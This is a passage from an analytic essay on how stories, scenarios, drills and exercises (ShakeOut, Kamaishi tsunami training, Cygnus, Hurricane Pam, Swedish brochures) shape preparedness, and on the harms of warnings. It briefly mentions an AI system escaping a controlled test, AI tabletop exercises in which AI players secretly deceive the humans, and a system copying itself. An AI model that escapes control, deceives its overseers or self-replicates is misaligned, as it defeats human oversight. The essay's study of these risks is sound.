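A researcher could compare the companies Citrini named with similar ones it left out. If the named companies fell much further than the others on 23 February, but not on 12 February, the scenario would be a likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Citrini presumably chose companies that already looked vulnerable, and the Anthropic announcements could have hurt them too.

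Even if the scenario caused the whole fall, investors need not have believed it. If they thought shares would be worth 38% less in Citrini's future than otherwise, a 1% fall in prices would require their estimate of its probability to rise by only

0.01 / 0.38 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The index recovered nearly three-quarters of its loss on Tuesday, helped by a large chip deal between Meta and AMD, according to Choe (2026), in *The AI love-hate trade roars*. The remaining loss corresponds to a rise of about 0.7 points. A frightening headline about the Dow Jones falling 800 points can come from quite a small change in what people believe.

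Critics checked the scenario within days. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier, and that replacing office workers on such a scale would require far more computing power and raise its price. The government response described in Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"* was dismissive and included no new policy. Investors who sold their shares protected their own money but did not prepare anyone for unemployment.

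### Questions and conclusions

Fiction seems most useful to officials when it raises a question they can check. Reagan asked whether hackers could break into sensitive computers, and Vessey could find out from people whose knowledge did not come from the film. Haldane's committee also set out to check a claim, but much of its evidence came from people who had read spy stories, so what looked like independent confirmation partly repeated the fiction.

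| Story | What it offered | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Riddle of the Sands* | A possible invasion route | Naval staff studied the coast and rejected it |
| Le Queux's spy stories | A claim about thousands of spies | A committee relied largely on reports from the public |
| *WarGames* | A possible way into military computers | Vessey consulted specialists and confirmed it |
| *The Day After* | A picture of nuclear war | Reagan already accepted that it would be terrible |
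| The Citrini scenario | A mechanism for an economic collapse | Analysts compared it with data on jobs and computing |

Checking whether a story's scenario could happen is useful even when the scenario turns out to be implausible. Naval planners who ruled out an invasion from the Frisian coast could spend their time on more likely threats. An official who accepts a story's conclusion without checking it can be right only if the author was right.

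Officials can draw answerable questions from a story about extinction from AI, even though they can't check the whole story at once, the way Vessey checked *WarGames*. After watching *Mission: Impossible*, for example, a president could ask whether an AI system has ever escaped from a controlled test, how quickly its developers noticed, and who has the authority to shut it down. The answer to the first question is yes, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. But experts would give the president conflicting answers about whether a more capable system could defeat every attempt to stop it.

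### The stories that moved nobody

These cases cannot show how often stories influence policy, because films that changed nothing leave no record. Reagan watched more than 300 films at Camp David during his presidency, and the cases here involve two of them. Even if both changed policy, the rate is roughly one in 150 at most. It would be higher for films about disasters, since most of the others he watched were comedies, westerns and musicals with no warning to act on. Nobody appears to have calculated that rate.

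Someone who watches that many films will also have seen one on almost any subject before making a decision about it. Suppose a president sees ten films a year that touch on some danger, and each has a 10% chance of matching a policy he will sign within the following year for unrelated reasons. The chance of at least one match in a year is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so coincidence alone would produce a good anecdote about every 18 months. Film-makers, campaigners and aides all have reasons to repeat it.

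Some influence will also go unrecorded, because officials may prefer to credit an intelligence report rather than a thriller, or may forget where they first came across an idea. A historian could reduce both problems by starting with a president's complete viewing list and picking out every film about a danger before looking at what happened next. The historian would then search the archives for questions, memos and decisions on each subject, and give films followed by none of these the same weight as *WarGames*.

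## Drills, brochures and exercises that preceded real disasters

Unlike films and scenarios, which can make officials ask about a danger, drills and exercises give people practice at responding to it. When a real disaster comes, researchers can also check whether people did what they had rehearsed, which is a better test than an opinion survey.

### Rehearsing an earthquake

In May 2008, scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) and their partners described in detail a hypothetical magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas Fault in California. USGS geologists chose the magnitude based on how much strain had built up on the fault. They expected such an earthquake to kill 1,800 people, injure 50,000 and cause $200 billion in damage, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Predict $200B in Damage From Southern California Earthquake* (2008). In *The ShakeOut Scenario*, Jones,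 Bernknopf and colleagues (2008) warned that this exact earthquake might never occur, but argued that its lessons would apply to many others.

The scenario became the basis of a drill that November. More than 5,000 emergency responders and recovery staff took part in the official exercise, according to USGS's *ShakeOut Earthquake Scenario Completed*. Another 5.4 million people in southern California signed up for the Great ShakeOut, in which everyone drops to the floor at the same time, takes cover under a table and holds on. By 2015 it had 43.9 million participants worldwide, according to *Great ShakeOut Earthquake Drills*, written by its organisers (Benthien, Wood and Long, 2016).

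High participation in a drill does not prove that people learned from it. In *Preparing for a "Big One"*, Jones and Benthien (2011) report that over 90% of the Great ShakeOut registrants surveyed a year later saw better preparedness at their organisation, but Jones and Benthien had both helped create the drill. For *Who Participates in the Great ShakeOut?*, Adams, Karlin and colleagues (2017) emailed a survey to all 18,411 people on the 2008 register, and 2,052 completed it. The respondents were probably the keenest registrants, yet 29% of them had not done the drill. Those who had done only the drill knew more about what to do in an earthquake than those who had done almost nothing, but were no more confident that they could prepare for one. People who had also gone to planning meetings or helped others get ready were more confident, though they may have been more confident beforehand.

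Real earthquakes provide stronger evidence. *Evaluation of the ShakeOut earthquake drill and use of protective actions* (Vinnell, Becker and Johnston, 2021) found that people in New Zealand who had taken part in ShakeOut were more likely to drop, cover and hold on during a real earthquake. The drill may not explain all of the difference, because cautious people may be more likely both to join a drill and to take cover. Most of those who had not protected themselves said that the shaking was too short or too weak. They had misunderstood the drill, because people need to take cover before the strong shaking arrives.

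People also seem to learn only the version of a drill they practise. QuakeCoRE's *Can we make communities more resilient after earthquakes?*, which describes the same research, reports that 51% of 1,510 people knew what to do indoors but only 14% knew what to do outdoors. Some people don't practise at all, and volunteers who watched the drills for *Exploring the barriers for people taking protective actions* (McBride, Becker and Johnston, 2019) named embarrassment as a leading reason.

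Adams, Tobin and colleagues (2022), in *The generational gap*, interviewed 118 people after damaging earthquakes in Alaska in 2018 and California in 2019. Children most often dropped, covered and held on. Adults were less predictable, and some froze, ran outside or stood in a doorway. American schools in earthquake zones drill their pupils regularly, while many adults grew up with the old advice about doorways. The comparison wasn't randomized, but regular practice probably explains part of the difference.

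General awareness may help much less. *Fall patterns and outcomes after a moderate urban earthquake without structural collapse* (2026) examined people hurt in an earthquake in Istanbul, a city with established awareness programmes. All the recorded injuries came from people's own movements, such as falling on stairs or jumping from a height. The study covered only the injured, so it can't show how many residents stayed calm.

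### Advice and example

Storing water or making a family plan takes more effort than getting under a table, and nobody schedules a time for it. For *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards* (2012), Wood, Mileti and colleagues interviewed adults in 3,300 American households by telephone in 2007 and early 2008. They asked about four preparations: making an emergency plan, storing supplies, buying safety equipment and copying important documents. For each, they asked whether people had received information about it, knew anyone who had done it, and had done it themselves. The average household had done 1.2 of the four.

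Knowing other people who had prepared was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.33. This means that someone one standard deviation above average on that measure had prepared 0.33 standard deviations more, after allowing for the other factors. Both counts run from 0 to 4 and have the same standard deviation, 1.3, so each extra preparation that people had noticed among acquaintances went with about a third of an extra preparation at home. The coefficient for receiving information was 0.17. Seeing others prepare also went with a stronger belief that preparations work, which adds only

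0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.03

to the first figure, so most of the link doesn't run through that belief.

These figures come from one round of interviews with a 35% response rate. Careful people may choose careful friends, or persuade their friends to store water, and either would produce the same pattern.

Wood and colleagues conclude that campaigners should tell people what to do rather than describe the risk. Their data do not fully support this, because they asked only about information on actions and never compared it with a message about the danger alone. Stronger support comes from a randomised Red Cross study from 1992, cited by Benthien and colleagues, in which preparedness rose among people who saw pictures of what to do and fell among those who saw pictures of disasters. The fall is an exception to Tannenbaum's finding that frightening messages do not backfire.

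If seeing others prepare influences people as much as it seems to, a household that prepares for an AI-driven attack may lead its neighbours to prepare too. They can see containers of water in a garage and store some themselves, whatever disaster the owner had in mind.

### Tsunami training in Kamaishi

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami left more than 1,000 people dead or missing in the Japanese city of Kamaishi. *Tsunami drills paid off for hundreds of children* reports that only five of the city's 2,924 elementary and junior high school pupils were among them. Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University, had worked with the city's teachers since 2004, but fewer than 10% of pupils evacuated in 2006, according to the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*.

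Katada taught three rules, which the Government of Japan's *Lessons from Disasters* calls principles of evacuation. Children should distrust assumptions about a tsunami's size, do the best they can in the circumstances, and start running without waiting for others. In 2011, students at Kamaishi East Junior High School ran uphill, and younger children from the elementary school next door followed. When their planned refuge looked unsafe, they went higher. The tsunami overwhelmed both schools.

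*The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity* (Katada and Kanai, 2016) credits the training for the pupils' high survival rate, though Katada was assessing his own programme. About 0.17% of pupils died, compared with roughly 2.5% of the city's 40,000 or so residents. But the tsunami came on a Friday afternoon, when most children were with their teachers, and the water overwhelmed only three of the city's 14 schools. Four of the five children who died had been absent or had gone home early.

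Most children elsewhere on that coast who were with their teachers also survived. The exception was Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, where teachers kept pupils in the playground for most of an hour and 74 children died. The fairest comparison is therefore between Okawa and the schools close to the sea in Kamaishi. It suggests that running at once, as practised, can save hundreds of lives, but two or three schools are too few to show how much of the difference came from training.

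The training may also have helped families. In the Japanese magazine Wedge, Katada described how parents and children drew evacuation maps together. According to early figures, 31 parents of elementary school pupils had died, a lower proportion than in the general population. Age may partly explain the difference, because many of the tsunami's victims were elderly, while most parents of young children are fit enough to run uphill.

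A drill in the same city may have contributed to deaths by making the wrong evacuation site familiar. Residents of the Unosumai district had practised for a tsunami by gathering at a new disaster-prevention centre that was not a designated tsunami refuge, partly because the proper refuge was a harder walk for older people. Many people went to the centre on 11 March, and more than 160 are thought to have died. Elsewhere in his Wedge account, Katada says that the deaths of five children mean nobody can proudly call the education a success.

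### Brochures through the letterbox

A government can reach far more households with a brochure than with a drill. Sweden sent out wartime advice in 1943, 1952 and 1961, and again in 2018, according to MCF's *Download or order the brochure In case of crisis or war*. The 2018 edition went to 4.8 million households and covered storms and cyberattacks as well as war.

The following January, Sweden's civil contingencies agency commissioned a survey on the brochure's effects (MSB, 2019). About 63% of respondents said it had made them think more about how they would manage in a crisis, but only 22% had improved their supplies or plans at home. Of those who had done nothing, 34% said they intended to act later.

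For the next edition, delivered in late 2024, the agency also commissioned a survey beforehand. MSB's *Undersökning visar* (2025) gives the results:

| | September 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Know where to find information on preparing | 58% | 68% |
| Know how Sweden prepares for crisis and war | 30% | 38% |
| Plan to strengthen their own preparedness | 57% | 63% |

Each survey had about 2,000 respondents, so the margin of error on a change is roughly three points and chance is an unlikely explanation. The brochure could plausibly explain the change, but every household was meant to receive it, so there was no comparison group. War news can also affect these answers. MSB's *Undersökning om allmänhetens reaktioner efter skarpa krigsuttalanden* (2024) found that one person in three began thinking more about home preparedness after Swedish officials warned of possible war in January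 2024. The share who felt worried on receiving the brochure rose from 24% in 2018 to 39%.

People who plan to prepare may still lack supplies. In Origo Group's *Hemberedskap 2025* (2025), a survey of 8,108 Swedes, 61% said they had enough food for a week, but only 36% had enough to drink. Fewer than half had thought about other ways to pay if their usual method failed. Even partial preparation helps everyone by reducing how much emergency crews must supply. In a city of a million people who each need three litres of water a day, crews would have to supply three million litres daily, but only about 1.9 million if 36% of residents had their own.

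Brochures may be most useful to people who need the least help. The Swedish analysis *Medborgarengagemang i hemberedskap i kampanj- och kristider* (2024) found the most engagement among people who were already thought better able to cope on their own. A renter with little money and no storage space may read the same advice but be unable to follow it.

Norway sent out its own brochure in autumn 2024. A year later, 58% of adults said they had read at least some of it, and 59% of those readers said it had led them to do something, according to DSB's *Befolkningsundersøkelse om norske husholdningers bevissthet og atferd knyttet til egenberedskap* (2026). That is about a third of all adults, compared with Sweden's 22%. But some would have acted without a brochure, since 24% of Norwegians had told DSB in 2023 that they had improved their preparedness in the past year.

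The share of Norwegians who stored drinking water rose from 47% to 54% in a year. The share who felt fairly or well prepared to manage for a week without power, water or communications rose only from 44% to 47%, which could be due to chance. The share who knew where to find information from their local authority in a crisis fell from 41% to 33%. People seem to have been quicker to buy supplies than to learn how the response would work.

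### Nuclear civil defence

The American and British governments gave much grimmer advice during the Cold War. In the early 1950s American schoolchildren watched *Duck and Cover*, a film in which a cartoon turtle hides in his shell, and practised getting under their desks. Britain's *Protect and Survive* (1980) told householders to build an "inner refuge" by leaning doors against an inside wall and piling earth on them, and to stay indoors with enough food and water for two weeks.

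Some of this advice was physically sound. Radiation from fallout drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion:

| Time since explosion | Radiation level |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% |
| 7 hours | 10% |
| 2 days | 1% |
| 2 weeks | 0.1% |

Someone well away from the blasts could therefore avoid most of the radiation by staying behind thick walls for two weeks. Ducking can also prevent injuries. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, a teacher, Yulia Karbysheva, told her class to get under their desks. The shock wave blew in the windows and cut her badly, but none of her pupils was hurt.

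Critics thought the advice was misleading because of what it left out. In Square Leg, a British exercise in 1980, planners assumed an attack that would have killed around 29 million people, more than half the population. A refuge made of doors would have done nothing for a family in a city centre, and survivors would have come out after two weeks to a country without hospitals or food supplies. The historian E. P. Thompson answered the booklet with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*, in which he argued that such advice made nuclear war easier to contemplate.

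Thompson was right that the advice gave false hope about an all-out war, but it is less clear that it reassured anyone. Membership of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from a few thousand to around 100,000 in about five years after the booklet appeared, though the arrival of American cruise missiles was probably a bigger cause. In New York, protesters refused to take shelter during annual attack drills from 1955, and their numbers grew until the government abandoned the drills in the early 1960s. Because there was no nuclear war, nobody knows how many people would have followed the advice or how many it would have saved.

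### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Officials need to rehearse too, and they often use tabletop exercises. In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) brought officials from about 50 organisations to Baton Rouge for five days to plan for "Hurricane Pam", a fictional slow storm that pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans. The planners expected some 60,000 deaths. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city.

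The Pam exercise correctly predicted the deep water, the thousands of people stranded on roofs and the lack of power and shelter. Rescuers used some of its ideas, such as taking people by boat to the nearest dry ground and going back for others. But officials had not finished planning how buses would collect the survivors, and many survivors waited for days in the heat. FEMA had put off follow-up workshops because it was short of money for travel.

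The Pam exercise concentrated on what would happen after the storm struck, so it gave officials little practice at evacuating people without cars beforehand. Evacuating them might have saved more lives than better rescue. In Pam's scenario water came over the levees, but in Katrina flood walls also broke, so parts of the city kept filling after the storm had passed. Katrina killed well over 1,000 people, far fewer than Pam's estimate, mainly because most residents left in time.

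### Pandemic exercises and COVID-19

In October 2016 more than 900 British officials took part in Exercise Cygnus. It began in the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The official report concluded that the country's plans and resources were not enough for a severe pandemic.

Some of its warnings were specific, such as local officials' doubts that care homes could cope if hospitals moved patients into them to free up beds. In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes within a month, many without a coronavirus test.

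The UK COVID-19 Inquiry reported in July 2024 that officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus by June 2020. They had paused much of the work so they could plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. But the work did produce a draft law for an influenza pandemic, which became a starting point for the emergency legislation of March 2020.

The Inquiry's most serious criticism was that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only strategy, written in 2011 for influenza, was based on the assumption that the virus's spread was inevitable, and it concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. Cygnus was based on the same assumption, so participants did not practise mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a national lockdown. These gaps would have remained even if the government had acted on all 22 recommendations from the exercise.

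Other British officials had come closer in February 2016 with Alice, a much smaller, one-day exercise about an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants discussed quarantine, contact tracing and protective clothing, but the main strategy didn't change. South Korea, by contrast, expanded its capacity for testing and tracing after a real MERS outbreak spread through its hospitals in 2015.

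Hallett blamed "groupthink" among ministers and their advisers. She recommended holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and publishing the findings. Secrecy had made it easier to ignore Cygnus, whose report the government did not publish until October 2020. Britain held a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

The American exercise Crimson Contagion took place even closer to the real disaster, from January to August 2019. Officials from 12 states and many federal agencies worked through an influenza pandemic that began in China and reached the United States with returning travellers. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, ran short of masks and ventilators, and discovered that domestic factories could not quickly make more. The same problems recurred during the COVID-19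 pandemic in the spring of 2020.

The draft report was dated October 2019, so officials had only a few months to act on it. The exercise also gave no warning of a serious early failure. The federal government's own coronavirus test was faulty, and labs lost weeks in which they might have traced the first cases.

| Exercise | What it got right | What officials left undone | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
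| Hurricane Pam, 2004 | Deep flooding and mass rescue | Buses for rescued people | Broken flood walls; evacuating people without cars |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Overloaded hospitals and care homes | 14 of 22 recommendations | Mass testing, tracing and lockdown |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Shortages and unclear authority | Most repairs, with only months available | A faulty test |

Like the stories that reached presidents, these exercises are famous because of what followed, so they cannot show how often an exercise anticipates a real crisis. But in all three, officials found weaknesses within a day or a week. Fixing them required money and years of attention, which an exercise does not provide.

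### Preparedness scores

Death rates in the United States and Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic cast some doubt on whether exercises and plans help. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked 195 countries on matters such as laboratories, emergency plans and hospital capacity. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. Both went on to have some of the highest death rates from COVID-19 among rich countries.

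The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in a 2022 *Lancet* study. Higher preparedness scores were not associated with fewer infections or with a lower death rate among the infected. Countries where people trusted the government and each other more had fewer infections.

Raw comparisons can hide a benefit, because the countries with high scores tend to be rich and to have many old people. Suppose, with invented figures, that the disease kills 4% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. A well-prepared country, where 20% of people are over 65, limits infections to a quarter of the population. A badly prepared one, where 5% are over 65, lets half the population catch it. The share of each population that dies is

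well prepared: 0.25 × (0.20 × 4% + 0.80 × 0.1%) = 0.22%

badly prepared: 0.50 × (0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.1%) ≈ 0.15%

The well-prepared country halves its infections but still has more deaths per person. If the other country records only one in three of its deaths, the gap looks even larger.

In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and unrecorded deaths and found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. Several of the researchers had worked on the index and so had an interest in its success, but the adjustment is reasonable, and the earlier study had also tried to allow for age. The two teams measured harm differently, and the dispute remains open. Whichever result is right, the United States did much worse than its score suggested. The index measured whether countries had laboratories and plans, but not whether leaders would use them or citizens would cooperate.

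### Exercises about AI

Researchers have adapted tabletop exercises to AI, mostly for officials, company staff and other specialists. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and others developed, teams play governments and leading AI companies. Each turn represents a year or more, during which the teams choose technologies to develop, announce policies and negotiate. They can also act secretly, such as by stealing a rival's research. Facilitators decide what succeeds, partly by rolling dice.

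The designers reviewed 43 games held over four years. Players often raced each other to build more powerful systems, and espionage played a large part. Many also reached international agreements, but these were fragile. The evidence is mainly facilitators' memories and notes. The facilitators also wrote the rules, and players race more often in a game that rewards being first.

RAND's "Day After" exercises use a method its researchers developed in the 1990s for nuclear and cyber crises. Players first respond to a crisis set in the near future, then to a later and worse stage of it. Finally, they return to the present and decide what the government should do now to prevent that future. This last step makes the method more useful for prevention than an exercise that ends with the crisis.

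In one recent exercise, players advised the US president after cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, without knowing at first whether a hostile state, a group of people or an AI system acting on its own was responsible. Their advice depended heavily on who or what they blamed. Threats and sanctions can influence a government, but players had few tools against software that nobody controlled. An exercise like this can reveal that a plan is missing, as Cygnus did, but someone still has to write the plan afterwards.

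The exercise based on *AI 2027* is unusual because, while others play a president, company heads and Chinese leaders, someone plays the AI systems and chooses their secret goals. The other players must judge whether to trust advice from an AI that may be deceiving them. They can experience that difficulty in an afternoon, but the exercise probably makes a hostile superintelligence look easier to catch than it would be, because the person playing the AI is no smarter than they are.

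None of the three projects appears to have published a randomised comparison of players with non-players, or a count of plans players later changed. Players commonly say such sessions taught them something, but ShakeOut registrants said the same. Companies could measure something more useful, such as how long staff take to reach someone with the authority to shut down a data centre, and repeat the test without notice six months later.

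### What carries over to AI

In the drills that worked best, people knew the hazard, could respond with one simple action, practised it every year and had an agency responsible for teaching it. AI catastrophes share these advantages to very different degrees.

| | Earthquake | AI-driven attack on power or payments | Attempted takeover by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazard | Yes, from long records | The outage is familiar, the cause is new | No past case |
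| Simple action for households | Drop, cover, hold on | Use stored water, cash and a battery radio | None |
| Repetition | Yearly drills | An evening without power or cards | Only for officials and companies |
| Responsible agency | Usually clear | Civil defence, power companies and banks | Unclear in most countries |

In April 2025 a grid fault cut power across most of Spain and Portugal for many hours. Card payments failed, trains stopped and people queued to buy battery radios. An AI-driven attack could have the same effects, and many households lack the basic supplies to cope. In Norway, cyberattacks on control systems are the disaster that worries most people, yet only 42% told DSB they kept cash at home and only 44% that they had a battery radio.

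Unlike a storm, an attacker can also strike again when the power returns or send out false instructions in an official's voice. Sweden's brochure tells readers that if the country is attacked, any message telling people to stop resisting is false. Someone who learns this rule in peacetime doesn't have to judge whether such a video is genuine. Authorities could likewise tell people in advance which radio station will carry official instructions and what those instructions will never include, such as a request for a bank password.

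The people who most need to practise for an AI takeover that could lead to extinction are those who could stop it early. Staff at an AI company can rehearse cutting off a system that has begun copying itself, and regulators can rehearse giving the order. Judging by Cygnus, staff and regulators should vary the scenario, because officials who practise for a single kind of failure may build every plan around it. Both groups also need a deadline and a budget for fixing the problems they find.

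Ordinary people have no equivalent of getting under a desk. A government that advised them to store water against extinction would deserve Thompson's criticism, because the advice would imply a chance of survival that stored water could not provide. The same advice is honest when it is about power cuts, so a brochure on AI could specify which disasters its supplies are for.

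## Evidence that warnings and stories can do harm

E. P. Thompson feared that civil-defence advice would reassure people too much. Critics more often accuse people who warn about AI of frightening the public needlessly or making a catastrophe more likely. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave little support to another complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. But critics also blame warnings and stories for panic, lost trust, despair, arms races and violence. Some researchers think that stories about dangerous AI could teach AI systems to be dangerous.

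### Mass panic

On 30 October 1938, Orson Welles broadcast a radio version of *The War of the Worlds* in which fake news bulletins described Martians landing in New Jersey. The next day, newspapers reported terror across the United States. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that six million people heard the programme and that it frightened or disturbed about 1.2 million of them.

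Historians now think the panic was much smaller. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow pointed out in *Slate* in 2013 that a ratings company had telephoned about 5,000 households that evening and found only 2% listening to Welles. Cantril's audience figure came from a poll six weeks later, when the broadcast was famous and people may have misremembered hearing it. For *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), A. Brad Schwartz read about 2,000 letters that listeners had sent to Welles and the federal regulator. The play had badly frightened some of the letter writers, but very few had fled. Newspapers were losing advertising to radio, so they had a reason to make radio look irresponsible.

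In 1949, a radio station in Quito, Ecuador, broadcast a version of *The War of the Worlds*. When listeners learned that the invasion was fiction, a mob angry at the deception burned down the building that housed the station, killing at least six people. Their anger is a good reason not to disguise a story about AI as news.

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for half a century, found that people rarely panic in the sense of fleeing without self-control or thought for others. He argued in 1954 that people panic when they fear being trapped and see a way out closing. By this account, a warning of extinction is unlikely to cause panic, because people would see no way out.

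Lee Clarke made a similar case in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). On 11 September 2001, most people in the World Trade Center left in an orderly way and helped each other, and about 99% of those below the floors the planes hit got out. Clarke and Caron Chess later argued that officials who expect the public to panic can do more damage than the public. After Hurricane Katrina, the mayor of New Orleans ordered 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters, although many reports of violence were false or exaggerated.

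Calm people can still cause shortages if they all take the same sensible precaution at once. When a cyberattack closed the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, drivers in the south-eastern United States filled their tanks and emptied many petrol stations. An AI-driven attack on payments could produce similar queues at cash machines. A warning months beforehand would spread the withdrawals out, so in this case saying nothing is riskier than sending out a brochure early.

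### False alarms

Repeated warnings may do more harm than a single frightening one. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

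Simmons and Sutter used casualty records, so they could not observe whether people had ignored warnings. Surveys that asked people about this have produced conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), who surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, found no such relationship. In both studies, people had little idea how often warnings in their own county were false.

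In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants received advice each night on whether to salt a town's roads against ice, then decided whether to do so. They trusted the advice less when it was often wrong, but making it slightly more accurate hardly helped. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice made participants more willing to follow it and improved their decisions.

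Unlike tornado warnings, most AI warnings never clearly expire. A resident knows by the end of the day that no tornado came, but someone who hears of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years cannot call it a false alarm a year later. Warnings with dates are easier to call false alarms, as *AI 2027* will be if that year passes uneventfully. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests giving a probability with the date from the start, although their participants could learn from dozens of nights and the public will have no comparable record for AI.

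### Despair and distress

Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. About 56% agreed that humanity was doomed, and 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. But the survey cannot separate the effect of warnings from the effects of floods, fires and government inaction.

Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) looked at climate anxiety among 12,246 people in 32 countries. People who came across more information about the effects of climate change tended to be more anxious. Greater anxiety went with poorer mental wellbeing in 31 countries, with environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 and with activism in only 12. Correlations between climate anxiety and poorer wellbeing are often around 0.3 in this kind of research. A correlation of that size means that one accounts for

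0.3² = 0.09

or 9% of the variation in the other. Some of that overlap is probably due to people who are anxious about most things.

Following the same people over time gives better evidence. Kari Poikolainen and colleagues (2004) questioned Finnish adolescents in 1991 and again about five years later. Those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week had roughly twice the odds of a common mental disorder at the follow-up. If 10% of the others had a disorder, about 18% of the frequent worriers would. The fear came first, but a general tendency to worry could have caused both the fear and the disorders.

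Studies of AI anxiety are much weaker. Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia and reported that 96% expressed a fear of death connected with AI. The questionnaire probably accounts for much of that figure, since fewer than half of respondents in YouGov's American polls were even somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) found that bleak articles about global warming made some readers more sceptical, especially those who believed that the world is fair, but their samples were small. Distress does not necessarily make people give up. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) found that people who read an encouraging article about carbon emissions felt less at risk than those who read a pessimistic one, and that people who felt less at risk were less motivated to act.

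The closest evidence for AI comes from Hou and colleagues, who found that reading a packet of alarming articles lowered people's faith in safety testing. Nobody measured whether those readers felt worse a month later. Some distress is a reasonable response to a real danger, but it only harms a child or an anxious adult who can't act on the information.

### Arms races

In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning helped start the American bomb programme. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the programme continued. Szilard then tried and failed to prevent the bomb's use on Japan.

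Critics fear that warnings about superintelligence will have the same effect, because a machine powerful enough to end humanity also sounds like a machine worth owning first. Suppose that a government values winning an AI race at 100 and the loss from extinction at 1,000. Racing gives it an even chance of a victory it would otherwise have no chance of, but raises the risk of extinction by *q*. Racing looks worthwhile if

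0.5 × 100 > 1,000 × *q*

that is, if *q* is below 5%. A story that doubles the imagined prize raises this threshold to 10%. A story that persuades leaders of the danger instead raises their estimate of *q*, which favours restraint. The same scenario could do either, depending on which half of it a reader believes.

Vice President Vance seems to have believed the first half more readily, since he worried that China might not join a pause. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Neither example shows that a warning caused a race, since governments already compete over AI for ordinary economic and military reasons.

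The AI companies are a clearer example of warnings doing harm. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky may have done more than anyone to speed up AI, partly by getting many people interested in it and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but several founders of leading AI companies have said they entered the field because they thought the technology was dangerous and wanted it in careful hands.

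People who warn about AI reply that their message is that nobody can win the race. Yudkowsky and Soares made this the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the racing ending of *AI 2027* makes the same point. That is a fair description of what they wrote, but officials may still draw a different conclusion. A warning that includes a way for rivals to verify that the others are holding back, as *AI 2040: Plan A* tries to, at least gives leaders an alternative to racing.

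### Hype

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He says companies present their staff as geniuses whose work is dangerous because it is so brilliant, and treat technical progress as unstoppable. Journalists, he says, then assume that the people who build AI know best. He was dismayed that so few asked why anyone should trust the estimates of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, or Evan Hubinger, who stayed.

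Ball is right that building a system does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. The self-described experts in Kestin and Soares's audience also disagreed with each other. But Ball's claim about where the story came from fits less well with his own examples. Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking were warning about AI long before ChatGPT, and neither ran an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

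Knowing someone's motive for giving a warning also doesn't show whether the warning is true. Tobacco companies stood to gain if smoking was harmless, but researchers had to study smokers to find out whether it was. Ball thinks the argument should be about framing rather than probabilities, but a regulator deciding whether to allow an AI system still has to estimate what it could do.

A more useful question is whether companies make sacrifices that match their warnings. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has put millions of dollars into a political fund that opposes state regulation of AI. That is good evidence against taking the company's stated concern at face value. The article also argues that talk of extermination and lost jobs works well at conferences and in fundraising but has helped turn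 the public against the industry. If so, the hype may have made the companies look good to investors while damaging their reputation with everyone else.

### Violence

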